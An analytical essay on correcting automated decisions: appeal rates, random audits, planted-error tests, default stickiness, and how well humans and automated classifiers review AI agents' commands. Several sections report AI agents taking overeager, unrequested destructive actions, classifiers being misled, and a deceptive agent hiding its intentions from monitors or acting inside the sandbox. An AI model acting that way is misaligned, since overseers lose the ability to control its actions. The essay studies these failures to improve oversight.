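Some people never learn that they have something to object to. The Uber drivers in the Dutch case, for example, had been told too little about the automated decisions that cut them off. An outsider whose details an agent has published may not hear about it. For such people q is zero, however good the appeals process is.

Others know about the decision but not how to challenge it. Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports on a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults, a fifth of whom said an insurer had denied care for them or a family member in the past year. Only about half of those with a denial had challenged it. Many of the rest thought a challenge would make no difference, and many doubted that they had the right to appeal or didn't know whom to contact. That share is far above KFF's 11.5%, probably because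 people remember the denials they fought and count complaining by phone as a challenge. Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A* cites a much lower KFF figure for Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, where people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims.

Unclear reasons also make a refusal harder to challenge. One man in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, whose wife had cancer, asked eight people the same question about genetic testing and got eight different answers. The effort of challenging a refusal deters people too. A woman contesting a bill for an ultrasound said she was transferred back and forth and waited two or three days for each reply. Among people who challenged a denial of treatment and had received an answer, nearly 80% had waited at least two weeks.

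Illness makes it harder to object. The inspector general found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Many nursing home residents would need a relative or staff member to appeal for them.

People may also fear the consequences of objecting. Some patients in the focus groups said their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors while they waited for the insurer's decision. One man simply paid for his lab tests because he was afraid of damaging his credit. A courier could similarly be afraid to complain to a platform that decides who gets the next delivery, even if the platform would never punish a complaint.

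Finally, people may not object because the stakes are too small to justify the effort. This is often sensible for the individual, but an agent that wrongly withholds $15 from each of 100,000 customers has taken $1.5 million, and may receive hardly any complaints. A decision about a small sum can also have high stakes. Federal auditors found that one insurer had refused a 64-year-old with a pacemaker and chest pain a $150 chest scan because there was no earlier X-ray, and the refusal still stood three months later. The auditors' doctors thought the scan was needed to rule out a life-threatening aneurysm.

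### Which people object

The evidence suggests that poorer people are less likely to object, so when q is low, the uncorrected errors fall more heavily on them.

*Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) draws on a survey of 1,340 American adults about coverage denials and interviews with 110 patients, doctors and former insurance executives. Less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It* reports that someone earning $25,000 a year was 9 percentage points less likely to appeal than someone earning $100,000. People who underestimated how often appeals succeed were also less likely to try. Patients in worse health were less likely to win their appeals.

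Billing records show the same pattern as surveys, which depend on memory. Michal Horný, Alex Hoagland and colleagues examined 51,299 denied claims by privately insured adults from 2017 to 2019. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports that households with incomes below $50,000 were less likely to contest a denial, or to have a doctor contest it for them, and won less often. The difference in success rates was modest, at about 48% for low-income households and 52% for those with incomes above $100,000, according to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025).

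Poorer people also had claims denied more often. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, an earlier study from Horný's group, found that insurers denied 2.11% of preventive care claims from households with incomes below $30,000, compared with 1.02% from households with $100,000 or more. If a deployer judged its agent by complaints, the people refused most often would therefore be underrepresented.

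People with less schooling had more of their preventive care claims denied, but Horný and colleagues found no link between education and contesting a denial. Horný suspects that low-income people can't spend hours on the phone during the working day. If so, clearer letters alone may not close the gap.

The evidence on race is mixed. In the billing records, patients from marginalised racial and ethnic groups generally contested fewer denials than white patients but were more likely to win. The researchers suggest that some may have contested only denials that were plainly wrong. In the survey, however, Black patients on Medicaid were less likely to win. The two studies covered different kinds of insurance, so both results could be right. The first result shows why a group's high success rate isn't necessarily a good sign, since it can mean that people with less clear-cut cases didn't contest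 their denials.

Having someone to object on your behalf probably matters a great deal, but these studies measure it poorly. Horný's team couldn't see who had started each challenge. They had assumed it was the patient, then realised it could well be the doctor's office, which would rather collect from one large insurer than chase many patients for small sums. Insurance patients often have an ally with staff, records and a financial interest in winning. Couriers and refused tenants usually don't, so the insurance figures may overstate how often they would object.

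### Platform moderation in the European Union

Online platforms are a useful comparison because objecting to their decisions takes little effort and happens on a very large scale. The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove their content or restrict their account, first through the platform itself and then before an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that by February 2026 users had challenged 165 million decisions within the platforms, which had reversed 30% of them.

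It is harder to find out how many people didn't complain. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's tally of the platforms' official reports, lists 15.4 million complaints to TikTok over the same six months and a reversal rate of 46.2%. That is roughly one complaint for every seven removals, with about 6% of removals reversed. The units don't match exactly, because a complaint can concern an account as well as a video. The result is still surprisingly close to Medicare Advantage, although losing a video is usually much less serious than losing a treatment. A short online form may make complaining easy enough to offset the lower stakes.

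Reversal rates differ even more between platforms than between insurers. In Maynard's tally, YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions people complained about, Amazon 67.1% and the fashion retailer SHEIN 93.5%. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes, receives weaker complaints or is more reluctant to admit errors. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months. The Act allows such suspensions, and they may deter spam, but they could also discourage users who hear about them from making valid complaints.

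Very few people take the second step. Maynard found 14,989 disputes before the independent bodies, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. As with insurance, that rate comes from a tiny group of determined people and can't be applied to everyone else.

### Auditing the decisions nobody contested

A deployer can estimate how many uncontested decisions were wrong by carefully reviewing a random sample of them. Random selection is essential because it gives people who stay silent the same chance of a review as people who persist.

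For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), federal investigators sampled 250 denials, whether or not they had been contested. The denials were issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in the first week of June 2019. The investigators excluded three as ineligible. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules checked every remaining case, and doctors read the records if the answer depended on medical need. The investigators estimated that 13.3% of the insurers' denials that week were for requests that met the rules (95% confidence interval: 8.9% to 19.3%).

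The insurers reversed only about a fifth of these wrong denials within three months, or 2.8% of all denials. Most of the reversals followed an appeal, and the insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that somebody appealed. The implied q is at most about 21%, although the small sample makes this a rough figure. With q at 21% instead of 15%, review on objection in the refusal example would cost about $339 per refusal instead of $357.60. Review by default with the better reviewer would still be far cheaper, at $190.

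The 80% reversal rate among people who appealed can't be applied to everyone. By the audit's figures, only about one in nine of the denials that insurers hadn't reversed was wrong. People who appealed either had much better cases than average or won by supplying something new. New material probably explains some of their success, because insurers reversed about 6% of all denials in 2019, roughly twice the share that the auditors found to be both wrong and reversed. The auditors' interval for that share runs from 1.4% to 5.7%, so the two figures could be much closer than they look.

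Doctors and hospitals did somewhat better when their own money was at stake. The investigators also examined denials of payment for care patients had already received. About 18% of those denials were wrong, and insurers had reversed about a third of the wrong ones within three months. These results suggest that billing departments object more often than patients do, but they are too imprecise to prove it.

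The 13.3% depends on how the investigators defined an error. They counted a denial as correct if one doctor thought the treatment unnecessary, but three doctors had to agree before a treatment was found necessary. This probably made the estimate conservative. However, some insurers had applied extra clinical criteria, and the government's guidance was too vague for the investigators to say whether those were allowed. The result also describes one week in 2019, before later rule changes, so it can't be used as the missing figure for 2024.

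### How large the audit has to be

For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the share of audited decisions that were wrong and n is the number audited. If a deployer audits 400 uncontested decisions and finds 20 wrong, it estimates an error rate of 5%, give or take 2.1 percentage points. If it finds 100 wrong, it estimates 25%, give or take 4.2 points. The margin hardly depends on how many decisions the agent has made, so 400 audits are about as informative for a company with 3 million refusals as for one with 10,000.

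Suppose someone had audited 400 of the unappealed Medicare Advantage denials from 2024 and found 5% wrong. The estimated error share for all denials would then be 13.7%, give or take 1.9 points. Without the audit, it could be anywhere between 9.3% and 97.8%. At $30 a review, the price used in the refusal example, the audit would cost $12,000. If careful auditing cost five times as much, the total would be $60,000, a fifth of what the insurer in that example would pay each month to review all 10,000 refusals ($300,000).

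The formula doesn't work when the auditors find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If 1% of decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Finding none in 300 therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for refunds, but a 1% error rate among the unappealed Medicare Advantage denials would still mean about 36,000 wrong denials.

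A small audit provides little information about small groups. If 5% of a deployer's refusals go to people who don't speak the local language, a sample of 400 refusals will include about twenty from that group. The deployer can draw more cases from such a group and then weight the results to match the true proportions. The federal investigators used a similar method. To avoid overburdening the largest insurers, they took fewer cases from them than their volume would suggest and corrected for this afterwards.

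The sample of uncontested cases should be drawn after the deadline for objecting has passed, because some cases that are uncontested before then will be appealed. Hiding the agent's decision from the auditors and including some cases that the agent approved also helps, so that the auditors can't simply agree with the agent.

Like reviewers, auditors can be misled by an incomplete file. The federal investigators had this problem because they relied on the records insurers sent them. An auditor checking a courier's suspension would need to phone the courier and ask what happened at the door. Some people won't answer, and they may be the same people who didn't object, so the deployer should report how many it failed to reach instead of quietly replacing them with people who answered.

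An audit can also correct errors beyond its sample. After the investigators asked about one unpaid physiotherapy claim, the insurer found that its system had selected the wrong taxpayer number for the provider. The insurer paid the claim and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other requests.

Approvals need auditing as well. Insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024, and patients had no reason to appeal those, whether or not the treatment was worthwhile. Likewise, when an agent pays a padded invoice or lets a fraudulent seller keep an account, the person who hears about the decision benefits from the mistake. For such errors q is close to zero, and a deployer that relies on objections may never learn about them.

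## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

In the refusal example, the cheaper default depended on the *catch rate*, the share of wrong decisions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops or corrects. Review by default was much cheaper at a catch rate of 60% and slightly more expensive at 13.6%. A deployer can't measure its catch rate by counting approvals. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. To tell these two reviewers apart, someone has to know which decisions were wrong.

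### Habituation and automation bias

*Habituation* is the fading of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. A person who has approved forty harmless commands will probably read the next one less closely. Automation bias can affect even the first decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, overlooking problems that a system fails to flag and following its advice when the advice is wrong. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

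Rare errors are also harder to find. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people searched images for a target. They missed a larger share of targets when 2% of the images contained one than when half did, partly because they looked at fewer objects before giving up. An agent may therefore become harder to supervise as it improves, because its reviewers see fewer errors and could miss a larger share of them.

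There is some evidence that reviewers habituate in ordinary work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' proposed code changes, made by 400 people over seven months. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

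The researchers think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if the agents' code had improved, and the researchers did not measure whether it had.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of how well people review a coding agent's commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

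Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who get through fifty prompts may be faster clickers than average, which could explain part of the fall. At 5%, the reviewer in the refusal example would not be worth paying for even alongside an objection process, where the break-even rate was about 8.5%. This is only an illustration, because a doctor reading medical files could do much better or worse than a tester reading commands.

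Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the human and auto mode, the pair would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for auto mode alone. The testers would therefore have caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well.

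We can estimate the cost of those extra catches from the earlier coding example, which assumed that each check costs $1 of the user's time and that one command in a thousand is dangerous. In a million prompts, adding a human to auto mode would then stop about six more dangerous commands, at roughly $175,000 each. That is far too much to spend preventing $500 of damage, but even this poor human review would be just about worth paying for if the command could do $200,000 of damage to a live customer database. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on.

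The total of 943 also assumes that the human can't overrule auto mode. If users could approve whatever it blocked, many of the 800 commands might still run. People would probably check a command more carefully if it carried a warning, but a model that flags the right commands isn't enough by itself to keep them from running.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one version of the study, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants blocked only 54% of those seven, compared with about 60% for people who had to approve every action themselves.

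Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because their task was easier. They read plain descriptions such as "buy a $25 airport lounge pass" instead of shell commands, they saw at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. The errors were also different. Yan counted letting the assistant phone the airport unasked as a failure to block, but most people were happy for it to do so. Excluding that action, people who reviewed every action themselves blocked 68% of the rest. Designers can't assume the same human catch rate for every kind of review.

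### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also compared real coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level the company tested.

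This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because it started with flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 100 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,587 manual sessions and 4,167 auto-mode sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The model that graded the harm could also miss the same harms as the model that approved the actions, in which case it would undercount the harm in auto mode.

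Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work. This suggests that people engage when a decision seems worth making. The difference doesn't show that they catch thirteen times as many errors in plans, because most commands are harmless, and a user may reject a safe plan to ask for a different design.

### How much weight the study can bear

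Sampling error is a minor problem because, with 1,053 testers, the margin around 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The larger doubts are about whether the test resembles real work and whether Anthropic designed it fairly. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and automated approval lets customers give the agent longer tasks.

The testers had no files of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than real users. They also had less information, because the project wasn't theirs. A real user may know that a folder holds the only copy of a client's photographs, or that "clean up old branches" meant the ones on their laptop. The study could not measure how much such knowledge helps. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, which probably made them look better than real users.

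The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also supports the worry about stakes. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found much weaker bias or none.

But developers also report approving actions carelessly in their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files. The figure for everyone else was 67%, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Developers of safety-critical systems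 were more likely than others to approve six of the seven types of action without close review. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but they suggest that the testers' behaviour wasn't just a result of having nothing at stake.

The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of a separate result, in which auto mode withstood every attempt to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in material it read.

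The study is good evidence that an automated reviewer catches more dangerous commands than a person clicking through a long series of prompts. The gap of 75 percentage points is large enough that this finding would hold even if the design were considerably biased. However, the study is weak evidence about how well a careful engineer who reviews three database changes a week would perform.

### What automated reviewers miss

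In April 2026, OpenAI reported similar results for its own automated reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

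These numbers measure how much work the reviewer saves people, not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To estimate that, OpenAI tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of *overeager* actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised.

Before the August study, Anthropic had published a test with less favorable results for auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions from the company's own sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The table lists these results alongside the others the two companies published.

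| Automated reviewer | Harmful actions in the test | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | 88%, then 93% after changes |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Dangerous commands from the 1,053-tester study | 89% |
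| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic actions prompted by hidden instructions | 99.3% |

In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Users are well placed to catch this kind of mistake because they know what they meant. Asking "Did you want to delete the shared copies too?" would make better use of that knowledge than displaying the command and asking for permission. Anthropic called the system "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" for high-stakes infrastructure.

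Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also offers little protection against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

### When the decision is about someone else

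A careless reviewer usually loses nothing when the decision concerns a patient or a courier, whereas a developer who approves a bad command may lose their own files.

In the best-known example, from health insurance, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023, ProPublica) reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Company documents recorded more than 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

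Patients sued Cigna over the practice in July 2023. Cigna's refusals already had a doctor's name on them, so a law like California's, which requires a clinician to make the refusal, needs some way to check that the clinician opened the file.

Doctors can do much better when someone gives them a real case and asks for a judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI system's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led experts to change their answer on whether the proportion exceeded 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of the 67 and abandoned a correct answer in 38.

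The 38 harmful changes were about 7% of the 560 assessments. In some of those assessments the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make experts give in to bad advice more often, but when they did give in under time pressure, their errors were larger.

Judges often depart from algorithmic advice, but those departures do not necessarily correct errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites field studies in which people frequently overrode the algorithm. It also describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people who saw an algorithm's advice made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone. Their departures from the advice therefore reduced accuracy overall. In a study of sentencing, the convicted person's race was among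 the factors that predicted a departure. A deployer that cites frequent overrides as proof of careful review should also check whether the overrides were right.

The most encouraging evidence is from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) that gave caseworkers an algorithm to help them decide which families to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The caseworkers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow the predictions mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that people and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

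In this trial, caseworkers made the decision with the algorithm's help, whereas under review by default, a reviewer receives a decision that the agent has already made. For the most serious decisions, a designer could copy the trial's arrangement by having the agent gather the evidence and leave the conclusion to a person. An insurer's clinician, for example, would get the patient's records and the relevant criteria without a proposed refusal.

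### Ways to raise the catch rate

Giving reviewers fewer cases is an obvious first step. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so a system that refers five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that refers five. Its results come from a model rather than a test on people, but they fit the decline Anthropic measured. A good filter can also help with the problem of rare errors, because a larger share of the cases that reach the reviewer will be wrong.

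However, showing reviewers fewer prompts may not make their answers more careful. In Yan's study, some participants first set standing rules for what the assistant could do, and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who were asked about every action. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups did not see the same prompts.

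It can also help to have people review larger units, such as a plan. A plan shows the agent's direction and is easy to change before work starts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because of a risky command. A plan is a good place to spot a misunderstanding, but it won't list every command. Units can also be too large, since 55% of the developers found it hard to review large changes or changes across several files. For coding agents, it seems sensible to ask the user about the plan and have an automated reviewer check the individual commands.

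Whatever unit they review, reviewers need information that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, anyone who approves a routine-looking prompt to run "python3 setup.py" authorises everything in that script. A list of the files the command would change or delete would be more useful. Developers in the survey who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely, although they may have been more careful people to begin with.

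More explanation from the agent could make reviewers worse at catching errors. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its classifier sees a case, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages and the results of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. People may be just as easy to persuade. As a precaution, reviewers could record their own answer before they see the agent's. That takes longer, so a deployer would probably reserve it for serious cases.

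Workload limits protect the time needed for all of this. Anthropic's results suggest a limit well below fifty prompts in a session, though the study didn't test whether a break restores attention. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. A deployer can also record how long each review takes. Nobody could read the file in 1.2 seconds, but a long review time is only weak evidence that someone read it. In the code-review data, the typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell, probably because changes were waiting in a queue.

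Once reviewers reach their limit, the remaining cases should wait or go to someone else. If the agent's decisions in those cases take effect automatically, they will bypass review on busy days.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airports have long used a method that measures reviewers and helps keep them alert. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and then shows screeners how they did. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. US clinical laboratories must take a similar test, in which they process samples whose results the assessor already knows.

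*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment, they found 68.0% of the real targets without planted ones and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra screens that always contained a target. False alarms did not increase.

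The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. When all the planted targets were Ts, people got no better at finding Os. If a deployer plants only file deletions, its reviewers may therefore get better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing data leaks. The agent's own mistakes, including those the deployer finds by auditing uncontested decisions, are a good source of test cases. A simpler remedy, such as a countdown on the "approve" button, may achieve little. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work in which forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the problem.

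*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends adding synthetic failures to the cases that people approve. An insurer could mix refusals it knows are wrong into clinicians' queues and remove them before any letter goes out. If the clinicians catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. For a single clinician who sees only 20 planted errors a month, the margin on a monthly estimate would be about 21 points, so the insurer should judge individuals over a longer period.

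The insurer also needs to plant correct refusals and count how many the clinicians reverse. Otherwise, a clinician could get a perfect score by reversing everything.

Testing reviewers with planted errors will probably make them look somewhat better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) makes the same point but still recommends such tests for people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. It reports that nobody has published one for human reviewers who work behind automated monitors. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, so even reviewers who never missed an error would see only one flagged record in 2,000. A deployer with a similar arrangement should therefore plant errors in the agent's activity and count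 how many the monitors and reviewers together fail to catch.

The test should also record when the error was stopped. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The reviewer had caught the problem, but the agent could have done a lot of damage in the meantime.

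## Predicting whether the default will be kept

The cost comparison depends on people keeping the default the designer chose. If half of users switch off a review, it will stop fewer errors than the designer planned for. *Stickiness* is the tendency of a default to stay in place even when changing it would be easy. Defaults have a reputation for being very sticky, largely because of research on pensions. But human review of an agent's decisions differs from pensions in ways that can make its default much less sticky or much more so.

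### Why people keep a default

Changing a default takes effort. A person has to learn that the setting exists, work out what the alternatives do and find the right menu. If little seems to be at stake, leaving the setting alone is sensible.

Inertia is harder to justify, because people also put off changes that they want and could easily make. They have to make the effort now for a benefit that comes later, so waiting another day always looks better.

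People may also read a default as advice, which researchers call implied endorsement. A new user may assume that an agent's developer picked a safe starting mode. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, suggests how strongly an unnoticed recommendation can influence people. Fifty analysts worked with a coding agent, and a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's preferred method 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, and only 15% of them mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. The agent argued for its preference, which a setting can't do, so the trial is only an analogy.

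The last common explanation is loss aversion, which means that people mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. The default determines what counts as a loss. Users who start with approval prompts lose control if they turn them off, and they may mind that more than they value the speed they gain. Users who start without prompts lose speed if they turn them on, so both groups may prefer the setting they already have.

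### Evidence that defaults hold

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed its retirement plan in April 1998. Until then, employees had to sign up. Afterwards, the company enrolled new employees automatically, at 3% of pay in a low-risk fund, unless they declined. By mid-1999, 86% of employees who joined in the year after the change were in the plan, compared with 49% of those who joined in the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to sign up.

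Many of the new participants kept both the default 3% rate and the default fund, a combination that very few earlier employees had picked. Some of them would probably have saved more if the company had made them choose a rate. Employees who had joined before the change, and who still had to sign up, also became more likely to choose the default fund. Implied endorsement can explain this, but effort and inertia can't, because these employees had to make a choice anyway.

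In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to become one. When the default was to be a donor, 82% kept it, and when there was no default, 79% agreed to donate. Johnson and Goldstein also found that about 12% of people had consented in Germany, where they had to opt in, compared with over 99% in Austria, where consent was presumed.

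These figures measure consent on paper. A transplant also needs a suitable donor, a hospital that can act in time and, in many countries, a family that doesn't object. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised actual donations by about 16%, far less than the gap in consent. Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019) later compared 35 countries and found no statistically significant difference in deceased donation between those with presumed consent and those without. A deployer could make a similar mistake by counting decisions marked "human approved" instead of errors that people stopped.

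*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect of making an option the default was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: 0.53 to 0.83). By the usual conversion, if half of people would otherwise choose an option, about 77% would choose it as the default. But results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that fewer people chose an option when it was the default. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs.

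People show the same tendency with contract terms. In *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules*, Korobkin (1998) asked law students to advise an imaginary client in a contract negotiation. Korobkin varied which term the law would supply if the contract didn't specify one, and students tended to value a term more highly when it was the default. In a companion article, *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation*, Korobkin found that people favoured whichever term would apply if they did nothing, so they favoured a printed form's term over the law's default when the two differed. This suggests that the mode an agent starts in will influence users more than a company policy recommending a different one. The students had nothing to lose, though, so the size of the effect among real negotiators is uncertain.

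### Smaller savings and slippery defaults

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed pension savers for longer and found a smaller effect. *Smaller than We Thought?* examined nine company retirement plans and allowed for what happens after enrolment, including that many employees withdraw their savings when they change jobs. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6% of income. Automatic escalation, which increases the contribution each year unless the employee objects, added another 0.3%. Only about 40% of the employees with escalation as their default accepted the first increase.

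Reviewing an agent's actions is more like automatic escalation of retirement contributions than automatic enrolment. An employee can forget about a 3% contribution, but each increase takes more of their pay and gives them another reason to opt out. Approval prompts also give people a reason to opt out, many times a day.

*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes a default that failed in a different way. From 2010, the US Federal Reserve barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card purchases unless the customer had opted in. If a customer did nothing, the bank would decline transactions of these kinds that would overdraw the account. Banks earned a great deal from the fees, so they campaigned effectively to get customers to opt in. The customers who overdrew most often, whom the rule was supposed to protect, were especially likely to do so.

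The banks used each cause of stickiness against the default. They made opting in easier than ignoring their requests, recommended it, and presented not opting in as losing a form of protection. Willis concludes that a protective default is unlikely to hold when a motivated firm opposes it and has access to the customer, the choice is confusing, and customers aren't sure what they want. Willis thinks a default in that situation needs substantive regulation to support it.

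Willis's argument applies to many AI agents. A deployer that pays for human review may want less of it, and it also designs the screen where people choose their settings. Few users could say how many approval prompts they want or what a given shell command would do.

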